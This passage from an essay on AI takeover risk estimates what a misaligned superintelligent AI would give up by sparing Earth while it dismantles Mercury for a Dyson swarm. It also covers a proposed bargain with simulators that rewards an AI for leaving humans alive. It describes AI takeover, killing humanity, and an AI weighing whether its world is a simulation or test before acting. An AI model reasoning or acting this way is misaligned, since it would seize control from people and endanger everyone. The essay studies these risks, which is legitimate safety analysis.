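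Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest invasive species as a "more apt analogy" for AI. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction loses its food. But an invasive species that lives the same way as a native one doesn't need it, and may leave it a smaller role in the ecosystem or none. They argue that AI is like the invasive species because companies design it to do the work humans do.

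Landowners released North American grey squirrels in Britain from the 1870s. The greys digest acorns better than the native red squirrels and carry a virus that kills reds but seldom harms greys. They have replaced the reds in most of England and Wales without hunting them. This is a good model of displacement by something that takes over one's job. It is limited, though, because the introduced species that have wiped out natives were mostly predators or diseases, while those that only compete usually leave some of the natives alive somewhere. Predators are also less careful than Bengio and colleagues suggest. A predator that can switch to other food can eat the last of its prey, as the first settlers of New Zealand did with the moa, a giant flightless bird.

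Both analogies share a weakness because an AI would differ from any animal, including humans. Humans depend on ecosystems for breathable air, fresh water, soil and a mild climate. Most of the animals around them need the same things, so a law that keeps the air fit for people also keeps it fit for cows. Machines don't need oxygen, which corrodes them, and they could run in places where no mammal could live. An AI would therefore lack one of the selfish reasons that has kept humans from ruining the Earth for everything else, so in this respect the treatment of animals is too hopeful a guide to how an AI would treat humans. But this is only one of several reasons for restraint, and people pay guards to protect rhinoceroses even though no one needs rhinoceroses to breathe.

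Humans can't rebuild living matter into whatever they want, so a farmer who wants milk has to keep a cow. Human appetites are also limited, while a machine economy's use of materials may not be. Better technology can help a weaker species, as when vegetable oil removed much of the reason to kill whales. But people had wanted only the oil and had no other use for the waters where whales lived. When farmers found a substitute for the horse's work, they could put its pasture to better use. Humans are more like the horse, because they live on land and ore that an AI could use even if it had no interest in their bodies or labour.

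The third difference is that humans evolved to compete, and an AI would not have. Natural selection gave people a taste for meat and fat and a wish to outdo their neighbours, which explain much of the hunting. An AI without these appetites has less reason to consume anyone directly, so the human record may overstate that risk, though not the risk of displacement. Natural selection also gave people sympathy for creatures that sing and nurse their young, which helped whales far more than beetles. An AI without the appetites might lack the sympathy too, unless it had learned it from people.

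## What it would cost an AI to spare the Earth

A small w can be enough when R is also small, as with Europe's wolves. People who expect an AI to leave humans alone often argue similarly that the solar system is so large that an AI could build almost everything it wanted without touching the Earth. The strength of this argument depends on what the AI would build and what it would lose by working around one inhabited planet.

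### Taking Mercury apart

An AI that wanted a great deal of energy would have to get it from the Sun. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculates that fusing all the heavy hydrogen in the Earth's oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. The AI would therefore have a reason to build a Dyson sphere. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the term to a 1960 paper by Freeman Dyson, though science-fiction writers had the idea in the 1930s.

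Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, and found that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch them. To capture that output, they propose using material from Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. This is more than a mirror needs.

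Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 79 minutes of the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. No machine could collect that much energy at the start, so Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, and each batch of collectors powers the making of the next. They assume that the process is automatic and that a new collector takes five years to make and put in place.

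Armstrong and Sandberg's other assumptions give a rough idea of how fast the swarm would grow. At Mercury's distance, the first square kilometre of panels receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable power, 300 megawatts, goes into launching material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so that is enough to launch 33 kg a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material becomes collectors, which cover about 670 square kilometres. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and that most of it would leave in the last four years.

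They mention the hot core as a worry, but their three-decade schedule includes no limit on heat. If only 1% of the energy needed to pull Mercury apart turned into heat on the planet, and its surface glowed at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C), radiating that heat away would take about 135 years. Breaking the planet into pieces would speed up the cooling by exposing more surface, but three decades still looks optimistic.

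Drescher estimates that, on the original schedule, sunlight on Earth would hardly change for 27 years and then disappear almost completely, mostly in the last two or three years. The land would freeze within months, and the oceans over centuries.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

The AI could prevent this by letting the Earth's share of the light through. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere around the Sun, and the Earth blocks a disc of it. With the Earth's radius r at 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun at 150 billion metres, its share is

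$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{(6.4\times 10^{6})^2}{4\times(1.5\times 10^{11})^2}\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. Arnault would never miss $77, but that doesn't lead him to send it to a stranger. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible things to buy. So an AI that used some of its resources at random would be very unlikely to use them to leave the Earth its sunlight.

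The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system protects humans by itself. An agent with no interest in the Earth would take all the light, because doing so leaves it slightly better off. But the comparison doesn't show that an AI would have no interest in the Earth, which Yudkowsky argues separately. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. Similarly, an AI would need some reason to spare the Earth, but a very weak one would be enough because it would give up so little light.

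Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, and less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. (Growing their food would take perhaps a hundred times as much light, since crops store only around 1% of it.)

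Letting the sunlight through is harder than the figure of $77 suggests, because the gap has to be wide enough to show the whole Sun. In one of Drescher's two designs, collectors move aside whenever they would come between the Sun and the Earth, which leaves a gap of about 5 parts in ten billion of the swarm. In the other, a band all the way round the swarm stays empty, which takes up about 4 parts in 100,000 of it. Drescher calculates both figures as if the Sun were a point, but it is over a hundred times wider than the Earth. At Mercury's distance, the light on its way to the Earth fills a circle about 860,000 km across, whereas the moving gap would be only about 5,000 km across. Through a gap that small, people would see a bright point instead of the Sun's full disc.

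The table gives the shares for gaps that would let through full sunlight, and what each share of Arnault's fortune would be.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| The light that strikes the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| All the light through a gap that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
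| All the light through an empty band | 7 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

Only about one part in 30,000 of the light passing through the moving gap would hit the Earth. The AI could catch most of the rest with more collectors further out, which would bring the value of the lost light back towards $77. An empty band would be difficult to arrange, because everything that orbits the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Turning each collector edge-on as it passed between the Earth and the Sun would be simpler.

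### The energy in living things

An AI that let sunlight reach the Earth might still burn the living things there for energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that living matter on land holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

The estimate of ten days is roughly right for land but too high for the planet as a whole, because the oceans contain very little living matter for their size. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants. Dry living matter is about half carbon, so its total mass is about 1,100 billion tonnes. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, roughly the figure for dry wood, burning it all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. On land this comes to a little over 100 megajoules per square metre, or about a week of sunlight at ground level. The whole Earth intercepts 1.5 × 10²²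 joules of sunlight a day, so burning all its living matter would release only as much energy as it intercepts in about a day and a third.

The Sun gives off as much energy as Earth's living matter contains, 2 × 10²² joules, in about 53 millionths of a second. Human bodies make up about a ten-thousandth of that matter, so an AI with a finished Dyson sphere would collect as much energy as they contain in a few billionths of a second.

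A young AI would see this differently, because early access to energy can matter more than quantity. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, and at that rate the energy in living things would last 35 years. If the AI's factories doubled in size every year, a tonne of steel today would be worth about 1,000 tonnes ten years from now. The AI might then prefer a forest it could burn this week to a far larger amount of sunlight that it couldn't collect for decades.

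Fast growth also limits how much time a head start saves. In the plan for Mercury, the collectors multiply more than a hundredfold every five years, so starting with a hundred times as many would finish the project less than five years sooner.

### Delay, heat and rivals

What those years are worth depends on how much the AI wants. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that the real cost of sparing the Earth may be delay. The quickest way into space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. The universe is expanding, and each year a few more galaxies pass permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. (An AI that stayed at home would lose about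 the same share of its future, since the Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years.)

Three galaxies are worth far more than the Earth's sunlight, but they are a tiny share of what the AI could have. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans, the level of kindness that Christiano thinks might be enough, would accept a delay of five years. At a trillionth, it would accept less than two days. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could lose the AI as much as one part in 100 million of its resources, so an AI willing to give up a billionth would accept a delay of only about five weeks.

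The delay might also be much shorter than this. Matolcsi points out that a careful AI would need time to think before launching probes it might lose control of, and that it could build its first factories on Mars. Gans's problem of trusting one's own helpers would give it a reason not to hurry.

Heat is a more direct threat to life on a planet that an AI uses as a workshop. Everything that runs on energy eventually gives it off as heat, and the Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. Drescher estimates that extra heat equal to 1% of the incoming sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C. An AI that kept to this limit could use about 95 times as much power on Earth as humanity does now. One that let the surface reach the boiling point of water could use roughly 180 times that much. If a smaller workshop meant a proportionally smaller start in space, the limit would delay the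 AI by about five years at the growth rate of the Mercury plan. The limit would hardly matter once most of the AI's machines were in space, where it could keep adding surface to radiate heat.

Finally, an AI that spared the Earth would have to guard against a rival AI that humans might build. Carl Shulman argued in a 2023 discussion with Soares that several AI guards for every person would not use much power compared with human bodies. Suppose each person's guards used ten times as much power as the person's body, or 1 kilowatt. Guards for 8 billion people would then use 8 terawatts, nearly half of humanity's present energy use but only 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

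All these losses matter most at the beginning, when the AI has the least to spare, but V and C would probably be larger then too.

### Observers and simulators

An AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth that reasons normally too weak to matter might decide the outcome. These include slight care for humans and the possibility that somebody more powerful is watching or will find out later.

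An AI that expanded into space might meet aliens who disliked what it had done, or who would pay to have humans back. Soares accepts that an AI might keep scans of human brains to sell to them, but storing scans takes far fewer resources than keeping people alive. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, and calculate that a gram of diamond could in theory store 5 × 10²² bits. Records for everyone alive would therefore fit into about 130 grams of diamond. The possibility of alien buyers is thus a better reason to expect an AI to store brain scans than to expect it to spare the Earth.

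Matolcsi proposes rewarding an AI for leaving people alive. Suppose that humans, or a civilisation like theirs, build an AI that shares their goals and then settle a large part of the universe. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and commits to letting people live freely on their planet for at least a billion years, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether its world is real before committing, it gets at most a computer to run on.

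An AI that takes over the real Earth then has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing the Earth loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated, so an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible does better by sparing it if

$$10p>1-p$$

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If delay costs the AI more than a planet, the simulators have to offer more. Matolcsi thinks that less than a ten-millionth of their resources would be enough.

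Soares (2022) had already argued against such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He sees no particular reason why simulators should reward an AI for being nice to humans rather than for, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. He also expects an AI to recognise the real world, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and because a stock market's reaction to superintelligent trades, for example, would be very hard to fake. And an AI wouldn't give in to threats, since agents that give in attract more threats.

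Matolcsi answers each of these points. An AI about to take over the Earth would naturally wonder who might simulate that moment, and the descendants of people who lived through it are an obvious candidate. The simulators would have the resources of many galaxies, so they could deceive a young AI even if humans today could not. They would also be making the AI an offer rather than threatening it, because an AI that refused would be no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

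The deal can also fail if too few civilisations keep control of their AI. Suppose that a fraction q of civilisations like ours do, and that each of them hands over a total of T planets. An AI that counts what it would gain and lose across all these civilisations spares the Earth if qT is greater than 1 − q. When q is 1%, T has to be above 99 planets, and when q is one in a trillion, T has to be about a trillion. Even a trillion planets would be a small share of what a civilisation could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 4 billion bright galaxies are within reach, and if each had as many stars as the Milky Way, a trillion planets would be one for every billion stars.

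But Soares suspects the outcome was settled long ago. If success would have required 75 coin tosses to go the right way, q is about 1 in 4 × 10²², and there aren't enough stars to trade for a single planet. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are that long. He also argues that the AI should consider every civilisation roughly like ours, including those that were more careful from the beginning, and not just the ways our own future could still go. His argument is stronger, because being confident that humans will fail is very different from being confident to one part in 10²².

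Some replies to Matolcsi raise more serious problems. One is that the AIs that win could also run simulations, and reward nothing in them for sparing humans. If AIs win far more often than humans do, they can easily devote more resources to simulations than humans can. This weakens the calculation with q and T less, because that calculation depends on what humans give in return and not on how many simulations exist, but it could lower p for an AI that reasons from the number of simulations.

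Another problem is that people alive today can't bind their descendants. Someone who has been safe for a million years may not want to give away ten planets for the sake of people in another universe. One reader compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money.

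Because the AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth, a weak reason for taking it could also change the AI's decision. A slight dislike of humans would be enough, and so would a small chance that some other simulator rewards ruthlessness. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all, or might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that extinction after a takeover is nearly certain, but we can't conclude from it that survival is likely.

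### Survival without control

Soares sometimes supports his prediction that an AI would kill everyone by saying that the survival of a few people matters little compared with the loss of the rest of the universe. In the 2023 discussion, Christiano objected that these are separate claims. An AI that keeps humans in a zoo and takes everything else has not killed them, even if that future is very bad. Shulman added that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He thinks they deserve an accurate answer about whether they will die.

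Soares replied that he was describing an AI with no interest in humans, and that he cares mainly about making the future of the universe good. By that standard, sparing only the Earth is almost a total loss, because the AI would still have more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's light and all the other stars, though it would give someone who mainly wants their children to live most of what matters to them. Matolcsi accepts both points, and wouldn't recommend his bargain to a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness, because it gives up several planets in one universe to save one in another.

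Human survival would also take continuous effort from the AI. Drescher notes that collectors would fail, drift and begin to shade the Earth unless something kept them in order. People on a spared Earth would be in much the same position as the North Sentinelese, who stay alive as long as a stronger power keeps making a small effort. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors can ever harm them, because people without power would have no way to object if it later changed its mind.
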